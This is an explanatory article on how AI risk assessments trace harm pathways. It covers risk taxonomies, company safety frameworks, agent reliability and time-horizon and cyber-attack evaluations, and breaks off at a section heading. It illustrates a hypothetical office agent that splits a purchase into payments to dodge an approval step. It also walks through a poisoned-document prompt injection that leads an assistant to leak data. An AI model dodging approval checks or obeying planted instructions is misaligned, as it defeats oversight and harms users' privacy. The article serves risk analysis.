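# How AI capabilities lead to harm, and how risk assessments weigh them

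## What counts as a source of risk

A risk assessment of an AI system is a study of how the system could contribute to harm, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Most of them concern general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and software agents, which people use for tasks that developers did not list in advance. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for such assessments. They largely leave the method undefined, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

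Safety engineers largely agree on what risk means. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, defines it as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition and also cites an older one by Kaplan and Garrick, which adds a scenario, or an account of what can happen. AI risk assessments rely heavily on the scenario because there are few past failures from which to estimate probabilities. An assessor has to start from a property of the system and argue, step by step, how it could lead to harm. A property from which such a chain can start is a *risk source*, and the chain is a *harm pathway*.

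A locksmith's ability to feel the pins of a lock and set them one at a time is a capability. Her knowledge that a popular brand of cylinder has a flaw is domain knowledge. Her picks, her van and the half hour she spends alone on a doorstep are affordances, and her habit of asking for proof of address before she starts is a propensity. For a burglary to happen, somebody must also bring her to the wrong house with a plausible story, and she must skip her usual question. Once she has opened the door, the open, empty house is a hazard, because nothing has gone missing yet. The harm occurs when somebody carries the jewellery out. Greater skill on the locksmith's part makes only one of these steps more likely.

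AI developers' published safety policies mostly concern what a model can do. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that these policies set thresholds for capabilities but not for the resulting risk. Touzet and colleagues, a group with nearly the same members, treat a capability score as an input to a risk model. The risk model's output has to be in units of harm and likelihood. To produce it, an assessor needs facts that no test of the AI model contains, such as who would attack, whom they would target and by what route.

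### The terms, and where they vary

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a full assessment method. It defines a *capability* as the ability to perform specific tasks or functions, from recognising patterns to complex planning. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats a more precise test from philosophy. A system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". By this test, a model that refuses every request for malware may still be capable of writing it.

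*Domain knowledge* is expertise in a particular field, such as software vulnerabilities, biological systems or human psychology. *Affordances* are the inputs, configurations and surroundings that let a system function and act on its environment, such as a web browser, a password or a faster processor. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a system's capabilities limit what it can do, and how close it comes to that limit in a given setting depends partly on its affordances. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a narrow capability becomes consequential when it operates through a powerful interface, while a strong score on a reasoning test does not show that a system can plan or carry out anything reliably.

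A *propensity* is what a system tends to do when it could act in several ways. Propensities need their own kind of measurement, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) shows with risk aversion. More capability normally improves the chance of success, but a propensity can cause failure by being too strong or too weak. One test item offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5), so reckless and overcautious systems both go wrong, and those in between succeed most often. In experiments on four propensities, systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes propensities in any judgement of how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm, and calls the science of measuring capabilities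 and propensities nascent.

Frameworks define these terms differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses "capability" only for the actions an agent can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. An agent disconnected from the internet therefore loses a capability under that definition, while under Wisakanto and colleagues' definitions it loses an affordance and keeps its capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, divides potential sources of risk into capabilities, propensities, affordances and contextual factors. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code. It classes weapons expertise as a capability, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues put knowledge in its own category and have no top-level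 category for propensities.

Researchers define "hazard" differently. Touzet and colleagues use it for the source of risk itself, so a dangerous capability is a hazard. Wisakanto and colleagues use it for a specific dangerous situation that a source makes possible. The second definition seems more useful, because one source usually makes several dangerous situations possible and the safeguards against them differ. *Harm* is the damage that somebody or something actually suffers.

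### The six elements of a pathway

Wisakanto and colleagues divide a pathway into six elements. Their names for these elements are more technical than the ones used here (for example, "source aspect-adjacent hazard" and "propagation operator"), but the examples come from their paper.

| Element | What it is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A capability, domain knowledge or affordance that could start the chain | Coding knowledge; unrestricted internet access |
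| Adjacent hazard | A dangerous situation that arises directly, or soon after, from the source | Bypass of security controls; expertise turned into a weapon |
| Intermediate steps | The states through which the risk passes | A laboratory synthesises a DNA sequence from an AI's specifications without a safety review |
| Propagation mechanisms | The ways in which the risk spreads, changes or grows between steps | Targeted misuse; accumulation |
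| Terminal hazard | The last dangerous situation before the harm | Infiltration of power grid controls; a breach of biosecurity containment |
| Domain where the harm falls | The part of human life or the natural world that suffers | People's bodies; public infrastructure; ecosystems |

To illustrate the elements, they borrow a case from a catalogue of ways AI agents fail. Pete Bryan led the work on the catalogue at Microsoft, which introduced it in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). In this case, an assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that before it answers a question, it searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input.

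The source of risk is the assistant's ability to manage its own data, in particular to take in outside documents. This creates a hazard because an attacker can write a document containing false information or embedded instructions and get it into the store. In the intermediate step, the assistant processes the document and stores it. The risk propagates when somebody later asks a routine question, the search retrieves the planted passage, and the model follows the instruction in it. The terminal hazard is the resulting action, such as forwarding sensitive data to an unauthorized person. The harm is a breach of confidentiality, in the domain of individuals' privacy and security.

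Microsoft (2026) describes a closely related risk, memory poisoning, in which an outsider plants instructions or invented facts in an assistant's memory. The assistant then treats them as the user's own preferences, so they continue to influence later conversations.

The planted-document pathway depends on more than its named source. An assistant without permission to send anything outside the company could read the hidden instruction and still leak nothing by that route. The source's label is also debatable. Wisakanto and colleagues call the intake of outside documents a capability, but it could equally be called an affordance, since it depends on which folders somebody connected. They deliberately allow their categories to overlap, and the choice of label matters little as long as the assessor lists the pathway.

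Some pathways are much longer and have no attacker. In another of their examples, an AI system makes biased diagnoses. Each error is small, but the errors add up with use, spread as other healthcare providers adopt similar models, and become entrenched as medical practice adapts to the systems. Eventually they cause a public health problem for particular groups. This pathway is mostly propagation, and testing the model before release would catch only its beginning.

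### Misuse and accidents

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with a system's help. The planted document is an example because the attacker meant harm, even though the person who asked the routine question did not. An accident is harm that nobody using the system intended, like the biased diagnoses. The propensity that matters most for misuse is whether the model refuses or complies, while its other tendencies matter more for accidents.

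Authors disagree about how to classify a system that pursues goals nobody wanted it to have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control among the malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. It defines loss of control as one or more systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This fits the report's definition of a malfunction, which covers any failure to operate as the developer or user intended.

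Wisakanto and colleagues instead separate hazards of incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something they do not want. Hazards of competence include both a system that skilfully pursues an unwanted goal and a model that gives an attacker excellent help. They expect the larger harms to come from competence, based so far on reasoning rather than measurement.

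The Code lists misalignment with human intent as a propensity, which makes it a source of risk. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is also one of the four risks that providers must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. This division is sensible because the tendency comes at the start of the pathway and the loss of control comes later. Calling both unreliability and unwanted goals accidents is harmless as long as assessors remember that a more capable model usually makes fewer plain mistakes but would pursue an unwanted goal more effectively.

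### Tracing forwards and backwards

An assessor can build a pathway from either end. In forward tracing, the assessor starts at the source and works out what could follow, usually with an event tree. The tree begins with one initiating event and branches at each safeguard or human action, according to whether it works. For the planted document, the branches might be a filter on incoming files, the search, the model's response to the instruction, and a check on outgoing messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the document gets past the filter one time in ten, a search then retrieves it half the time, the model follows the instruction one time in five, and the outgoing check misses one leak in ten. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one leak per thousand attempts. Each number has to be the probability given that the earlier steps have happened.

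Backward tracing starts with the harm and uses a fault tree to work out what would have to be true for it to occur. An engineer writes down an undesired "top event" and works down through its causes, which are joined by an AND gate if all of them are necessary and an OR gate if any one is enough. If the top event is that private data leaves the company, the planted document is one branch under an OR gate, next to a stolen password and a mistyped address. The document causes a leak only if it arrives, it is retrieved, the model obeys it and the model has permission to send messages. An AND gate joins these four conditions, so removing any one of them prevents a leak through that branch.

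An event tree contains only what can follow from the chosen initiating event, so the stolen password never appears in it. It also has no natural stopping point. Murray and colleagues criticize Wisakanto and colleagues' method, which goes through every type of source, for producing a systematic but "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". A fault tree wastes less effort because every branch leads to a harm that somebody cares about, but somebody has to name that harm first. A tree built around leaked data will not show that the same planted document could make the assistant give bad medical advice, and a harm without precedent may never be chosen as a top event.

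Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from both the source and the harm, which helps with these gaps but does not close them. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, their project's website, acknowledges that the full causal path between the two often remains unknown. An assessor may have a convincing account of how the path starts and ends but only a guess about the middle, and should label it as a guess.

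### From reactors to language models

Fault trees and event trees both belong to probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods for estimating how often a complex system will fail and with what consequences. The approach gained prominence in the Apollo space programme. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale application of both trees was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Nuclear engineers use the approach to estimate the probability of each sequence of events that could damage a reactor's core, and then add protection against the most dangerous sequences.

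The method works well when engineers can list a system's components. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a power network. An analyst diagrams how the generators, transformers and breakers connect, looks up or models the failure rate of each, and combines the rates mathematically. A neural network has no comparable list of components. Developers fit billions of numerical values to data, and no designer assigns a function to any individual value. Touzet and colleagues describe such models as "grown" for this reason. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, have not yet produced anything like a table of components with failure rates.

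Classical assessment also assumes that engineers can identify the ways a system might fail in advance. Jackson and colleagues note that a language model can fail in a way that hides the error in its output, since a false answer may read exactly like a true one. Unlike a valve, a model can also behave differently overnight if its developer trains it further, and a capable system may find a route to its objective that nobody included in the tree. The initiating events an assessor considers are also different, such as a user persuading the model to ignore its safeguards or a sudden jump in capability, rather than a broken part. Wisakanto and colleagues respond by asking for broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of exact figures, with a written reason for each.

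Engineers can still analyze the equipment around the model one part at a time, as they traditionally have. In the tree for the planted document, they can test and repair the filter, the search and the outgoing check separately. But they have no component failure rates from which to calculate how often the model obeys a hidden instruction, so they can only estimate this by testing the whole model on the instructions that testers thought to try.

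## Drawing up the list of sources

An assessor can trace pathways only from sources on the list, so the rest of the assessment will miss any source left off it. Someone who draws up the list from memory will probably include help with malware and biological weapons, because people in the field discuss them often. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to look beyond the familiar risks, and they offer a taxonomy to work through entry by entry. The EU's Code of Practice contains another inventory. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems*, an earlier inventory by Gipiškis and colleagues (2024), pairs sources of risk with ways of managing them.

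### Two inventories

Wisakanto and colleagues built their taxonomy by considering what any AI system needs in order to perceive its surroundings, process information and act. The taxonomy has five levels. The first has four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and "impact domains", the areas where harm occurs. The second level splits these into ten groups, and the third splits the groups into 61 entries, 43 of which are possible sources of risk. The fourth level consists of clusters of related hazards, and the fifth of single hazards. *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, a page on the PRA for AI project's website, sets out the top three levels.

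Only those three levels are meant to be complete. The hazards at the bottom are examples, and the assessor has to add others that suit the system, which can be done by borrowing from older fields. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattackers' techniques, has an entry for phishing. An assessor might derive from it the hazard of an AI system writing deceptive messages tailored to each recipient, and file it under domain knowledge, in a cluster on psychology and cognitive science.

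The Code's list of sources is in an appendix to the chapter that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. It includes 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources, and is explicitly non-exhaustive. Its scope is narrower than the taxonomy's because it covers only "systemic" risks, which the AI Act ties to the most advanced models and to effects that can spread at scale across the EU market. About half of the capabilities it lists are plainly dangerous, such as cyber offence or evading human oversight, whereas most of those in the taxonomy are ordinary components of intelligence.

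The table shows the taxonomy's sources beside the closest entries in the Code. The matches are approximate.

| Category | Group | Entries in the taxonomy | Closest entries in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Reasoning | 8, including deductive reasoning, moral reasoning and pathfinding | Long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising |
| Capabilities | Agency | 6, including autonomy, situational awareness and persistence of intent | Operating autonomously; reasoning about itself; self-replication |
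| Capabilities | General knowledge structure | 8, including procedural knowledge and the richness of the system's model of the world | Learning new tasks |
| Capabilities | Environment interaction | 5, including the use of software tools and physical actuation | Using tools; controlling physical systems |
| Capabilities | Richness of engagement | 5, including multilinguality and psychosocial navigation | Manipulation and persuasion; processing text, images and audio |
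| Domain knowledge | High-risk knowledge | 5: software and AI engineering; public security and critical systems; physical sciences and engineering; life and environmental sciences; social sciences | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Affordances | Operational | 6: system cybersecurity; release process; tool accessibility; access control; speed and scale; resource access | Access to tools and computing power; scalability; release strategy; infrastructure security |
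| Propensities | None | None | 10, including misalignment with human intent, a tendency to "hallucinate", and power-seeking |

Assessors also use the two inventories at different points. With the taxonomy, an assessor takes each entry and works out what harm it could lead to. A company that follows the Code first compiles a list of risks, starting from five broad types such as risks to public health or to fundamental rights. It then consults the list of sources when it analyses those risks, and afterwards writes scenarios for the ones it identifies as systemic. The company might therefore never consider a source that is unrelated to the risks it compiled.

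### What each list lacks

The taxonomy's largest gap is that it omits propensities. Suppose two assistants have the same skills, knowledge and permissions. When a step in a task fails, one reports the failure and the other invents a result. An assessor would fill in all 43 entries the same way for both, although the second is more dangerous.

Wisakanto and colleagues introduce misalignment later, as one of their propagation mechanisms. Going through those mechanisms is optional, and the protocol they recommend for a standard assessment leaves it out. Unwanted goals can still come up, because a few of their examples of harm involve them, but no entry prompts the assessor to collect evidence about what the system tends to do.

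An assessor could fill this gap by adding the Code's ten propensities to the taxonomy. They include discriminatory bias, "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard for legal duties), and collusion with other AI systems. The assessor would first need to divide some of them into narrower propensities that a tester could measure. "Misalignment with human intent", for example, is broad enough to include several of the others, such as harmful resistance to having one's goals changed.

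The Code also includes facts about the world around the model, such as the number of users, the balance between attackers and defenders, and how many malicious actors have the means and motive to misuse the model. The taxonomy has no entries for attackers. It covers the vulnerability of society, but under impact domains, so an assessor who skips that category will miss it.

The taxonomy covers more kinds of knowledge than the Code. The Code's knowledge-related entries concern cyber offence and weapons, and its 37 sources do not include knowledge of how a power grid or an emergency service runs. The taxonomy lists such knowledge under public security and critical systems.

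Wisakanto and colleagues also provide nine-step scales of ability. On the scale for how richly a system models the world, a system at step 3 can predict the direct consequences of its own outputs, and one at step 6 can model what other intelligent agents might think and do. Deceiving a wary person probably takes something close to step 6, so the scale helps an assessor estimate when deception might become a pathway to harm. The upper steps are much less useful. For example, nobody has a test for step 8, which refers to "transcendent or alternate planes of existence".

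### From an entry to its hazards

After listing the sources, an assessor still has to identify the hazards of each one. Wisakanto and colleagues describe two procedures for this, and an assessor can apply both to the same source.

In the first, the assessor imagines one property at the highest level that is plausible for the system and holds every other property fixed. Wisakanto and colleagues call this "bottleneck analysis", but it is different from looking for a pathway's bottleneck, which is the step that is hardest to complete. The highest plausible level may be well above the system's current test score, because it includes what the system might do with more computing power, different software around it or a use the developer did not plan. The assessor is looking for points where a gradual improvement makes a new kind of harm possible. Because only one property changes, the assessor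 can also tell which one is responsible.

In the second procedure, the assessor considers separately what happens if the system performs very well and what happens if it performs badly. These cases correspond to the hazards of competence and incompetence described earlier. Developers already have measures for much of the bad performance, such as accuracy, robustness and fairness. Harm from good performance is harder to test for because a system may pass every functional test and still cause it. An assessor who asks only how the system might fail would overlook this harm.

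Planning across tools is a good example, although it isn't a single entry in the taxonomy. It draws on pathfinding and "integrative cognitive orchestration", which are in the reasoning group, and on the use of software tools, which is in another. An assessor might take an office assistant that can search the web, read and send email, and make payments of up to $500 without approval, keep its knowledge and these permissions as they are, and suppose that it becomes as good at planning as it plausibly could.

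If the assistant plans very well, a dishonest user could have it research a hundred suppliers, write to each, keep track of the replies and send false invoices at the right moment. A weaker planner would leave most of that coordination to the user. The limit on the assistant's own payments would not help, because the victims are the ones paying. Good planning could also cause harm when the user is honest. An assistant told to buy a $2,000 printer quickly might split the price into four payments and so avoid the approval step.

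If the assistant plans badly, it might cancel a flight before confirming the replacement, or mistake a completed payment for a failed one and pay again. Longer plans also give it more opportunities to go wrong. By the time someone notices an error at the thirtieth step, the assistant may have sent emails that nobody can unsend.

Good and bad performance can also combine to cause harm. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a system that reasons and plans well but does not understand the side effects of its actions, and so carries out an unsafe plan competently. An assessor who treated good and bad performance as alternatives would miss this hazard.

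Wisakanto and colleagues help assessors judge severity by giving examples of harm at six levels. The examples cover the whole reasoning group, so some depend on abilities other than planning.

| Severity | If the system performs very well | If the system performs badly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | It helps to discover a new scam, which thieves use a handful of times to steal about $20 million | It settles on a poor solution, and people rely on outdated or flawed reasoning |
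| 2. Tragic | A sizeable group becomes overdependent on it and loses knowledge | Overconfidence in weak predictions leads to systematic misjudgements |
| 3. Severe | Attackers use its planning ability in a massive attack on critical infrastructure | Flawed causal models lead to disastrous decisions in a financial market or a nuclear power plant |
| 4. Devastating | Its rapid advances outpace human oversight and lead to cyberattacks worldwide | It overlooks key considerations in a high-risk field, with losses equivalent to $500 billion |
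| 5. Extreme | It pursues a goal in a runaway way that people struggle to stop | It governs large parts of an economy, misunderstands its aims and takes radical actions |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | It creates and uses new weapons of mass destruction | Leaders rely on its geopolitical advice, which ignores crucial alternatives |

The middle column gets worse from row to row because the system becomes more capable. In the right-hand column, the system's mistakes stay much the same, but people entrust it with more, from a power plant to an economy and finally a country's foreign policy. The office assistant with its $500 limit could not cause the harms in the lower right of the table, however badly it planned. Anyone who holds permissions fixed, as the first procedure requires, should therefore stop at the row that the system's actual setting allows, and reconsider if somebody extends its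 access.

The examples are imagined, so a vivid one at level 6 is not evidence that the harm is likely. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may anchor on the categories and examples provided and fail to consider more unusual risks. Assessors would be sensible to list the hazards they can think of before looking at the table.

Changing one property at a time also misses harms that arise only when several change together, which need a separate step.

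### Breadth and depth

The procedures take a lot of work. An assessor who asks two questions about each of the 43 sources has 86 to answer before writing any scenarios. Assessors can reduce the load by rating whole groups instead of single entries, as the recommended standard protocol does, but Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the deeper versions may be impractical for a small organisation or an urgent decision. They set no fixed stopping point, but ask assessors to give a written reason for moving on.

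They chose breadth because they preferred "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. As a result, each pathway gets less attention than a specialist would give it.

Most AI companies have chosen short lists. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve monitor only two to four areas of risk, usually drawn from cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Only Google DeepMind covers all four areas that the researchers looked for. Most companies do not explain why they left risks out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining this.

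Whether a company lists harms before or after it models threats matters as much as how many harms it lists. Meta, which received the highest score for risk modelling, develops threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome it has already named. Working backward from named outcomes cannot reveal that one is missing from the list. Open-ended testing for unknown dangers could, but no company scored above 10% for committing to search for new areas of risk in this way. This suggests that companies generally choose their categories first and build their threat models to fit. Meta is a partial exception, since it holds periodic threat-modelling exercises that could add "entirely new risk domains".

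These scores measure what companies promise in public, and a company may do more internally. They also describe the policies at one point in time. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues had assessed.

Developers have good reasons to keep the list short. Few specialists can build a convincing threat model of a biological attack, and the work takes them a long time, so spreading them across dozens of entries could leave every pathway poorly understood. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk. Between them, the criteria require that a risk be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Cohere excludes autonomy and self-replication because it thinks studies of how likely they are to cause real harm lack mature methods and clear threat models.

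The case for concentrating effort is strong, but the measurability criterion and Cohere's argument are weaker. Poor evidence about a risk leaves its size uncertain, and that is no reason to treat it as small. If companies wait for good measurements before they list a risk, people have less reason to develop those measurements. A short list is also worthwhile only if it leads to deeper analysis of each risk, and so far it has led to little. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and that no company publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models.

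Experts worry about many more risks than companies track. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 272 specialists who rated 24 kinds of AI risk for the years 2025 to 2030. They gave 18 of these risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, if business continued as usual. These estimates are judgements rather than measured frequencies, and the threshold for losses is far easier to reach than the one for deaths. Even so, they make it hard to defend a list of three or four risks without giving reasons for leaving out the others.

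Saeri and colleagues also searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample excludes several leading developers that are not publicly listed, and companies may consider risks that they don't mention in their public documents.

Some of the risks that most worried the specialists would not appear in either inventory of sources. One is "competitive dynamics", in which companies and states race to deploy AI at the expense of safety. It comes from the people and institutions around a system, so an assessor is more likely to find it by starting from a harm and working backwards.

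The Code offers a workable compromise. Companies must always assess its four specified risks and also compile a wider list, drawing on examples such as major accidents, harm to democratic processes and concentration of power. Its testing rules require open-ended work to uncover unexpected behaviour. An assessor without a large team could follow the same pattern by skimming the taxonomy's groups, adding the Code's propensities, and then choosing a few pathways to study in detail. The assessor should record the reason for each exclusion, so that a reviewer can challenge it and a later assessor can tell when it no longer holds.

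## Planning and acting across many tools

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an *agent*, developers add software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next action. This cycle repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or cost.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to move the shop to a new web host. The agent has to break the job into steps, such as copying the product pages, transferring the customer accounts and redirecting the web address, and choose a tool for each. It has to keep track of what it has already done, because running a step twice might email every customer twice. If a transfer fails halfway, the agent has to notice, work out why and try something else. It has to keep to the owner's goal even after hundreds of actions, when the original request is a tiny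 part of the text it is processing.

Wisakanto and colleagues list "persistence of intent" as a separate capability. Their term "integrative cognitive orchestration" is harder to interpret, but it appears to mean combining mental skills such as inference, knowledge of several fields and an understanding of other people. They suggest that assessors work out how much of it a system would need for sophisticated social manipulation or strategic deception. Moving the shop takes a lot of planning but little orchestration. A con artist's plan may be simple, but she needs more orchestration because she has to adjust her story to each reply while remembering what she said last week.

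Planning creates risk mainly by connecting other sources of risk. The office assistant that sends false invoices to a hundred suppliers uses planning to combine web search with email. Coordinating such a fraud used to take a person's time, which limited how many attempts one person could make.

### Reliability per step

If a plan has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole plan succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 95% of steps right therefore completes a 30-step plan only about 21% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the plan about 74% of the time.

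| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | Shortest plan that fails more often than it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 693 steps |

A small improvement in an agent's reliability at each step makes much longer plans possible. Raising its success rate per step from 95% to 99% makes the plan it can complete half the time about five times as long, though the gain looks modest on a test of single steps.

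Recovery from errors has the same effect. If an agent fails 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five of those failures, its effective success rate per step is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and its chance of completing 30 steps rises from 21% to 74%. If it repairs only half of them, the chance is about 47%. An agent can recover only if it notices the error and the error is reversible. For example, it can retry a failed download, but it can't restore a deleted file that has no backup.

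The formula also assumes that failures are random, but the evidence suggests that they often are not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each agent six times on each of its test tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on only one task in 64.

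This matters for misuse because attackers can try again. If a plan has a 21% chance of success and attempts are independent, ten attempts will produce at least one success 91% of the time. But if the plan includes a step the model cannot do, all ten will fail at that step. An assessor learns more from finding this bottleneck in the pathway than from an average success rate.

### Measuring planning by the length of tasks

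Nobody measures per-step reliability directly, partly because there is no natural way to count steps. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

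Time horizons have grown faster than specialists expected. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours near the top of her range. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that by March METR had estimated about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, and her forecast already looked too low.

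METR published its latest update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year, so an assessment from last spring is a poor guide to what an agent can do now.

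The trend is better established than any single figure. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which were eight hours or longer. It had timed people on only five of those long tasks and used estimates for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The November update added much longer tasks.

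The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times, including those from people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Another reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

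METR's original tasks are also cleaner than most work. They are self-contained, they come with full instructions, and a program can check the answer. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. For the November update it added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relates. The research group Epoch AI had a similar result when it gave six models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest overall capability scores, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

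An assessor can use this difference between checkable work and judgement when tracing a pathway. Many steps of a computer break-in are easy to check, since a password either works or doesn't. Deciding which stolen documents matter, or whether a strange result means something has gone wrong, is closer to the work at which models are still weak. The relevant success rate also depends on the harm that failure would do to the user. A 50% horizon, or one at an even lower success rate, is relevant to an attacker who loses little by failing. METR's 80% horizon still allows failure on one task in five, which few owners would accept from an agent that manages their company's records.

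### Simulated attacks on networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests planning in a setting closer to a particular harm, cyberattacks. Much of its cyber testing uses "capture the flag" tasks, where a model must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But each task tests a specific skill in isolation, while a real attack requires dozens of connected steps across several machines.

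AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the figures rose in May to six of ten for Mythos Preview and three of ten for GPT-5.5.

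At first, neither model completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. In May, Mythos Preview completed it too, in about three out of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI limits how much text a model may process in its separate cyber time-horizon tests. The researchers expected that without this limit, success rates would be too high to estimate the time horizon reliably.

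Under the per-step formula, completing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts corresponds to roughly 96% success per step, and in six of ten to roughly 98%. At a constant 96%, an agent would average about 18 steps before its first failure, fewer than the 22 that Mythos Preview managed in April. This suggests that the model handled most steps well and got stuck at a few hard ones. With only ten attempts, the true success rate behind three successes could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the April results don't show which of the two models was better.

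The simulations left out much of what makes real attacks difficult. They had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. On a real network, someone might notice the intrusion at step 12 and disconnect the machine. The simulated networks were also built to be vulnerable, so each contained a route to the end, while a real attacker doesn't know whether one exists. However, a criminal can look for one of the many badly defended organisations.

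Defenders will also use these models. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, describes work by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre on using them to protect public services. The simulations don't measure whether attackers or defenders gain more. They are good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network without help, but weaker evidence about a network that somebody is monitoring. An assessor should therefore no longer treat coordinating many steps as a bottleneck when the network is weakly defended.

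Testing of this kind carries its own risk. In July 2026, agents with internet access took potentially harmful actions during an AISI evaluation.

### A misuse pathway: the 2025 espionage campaign

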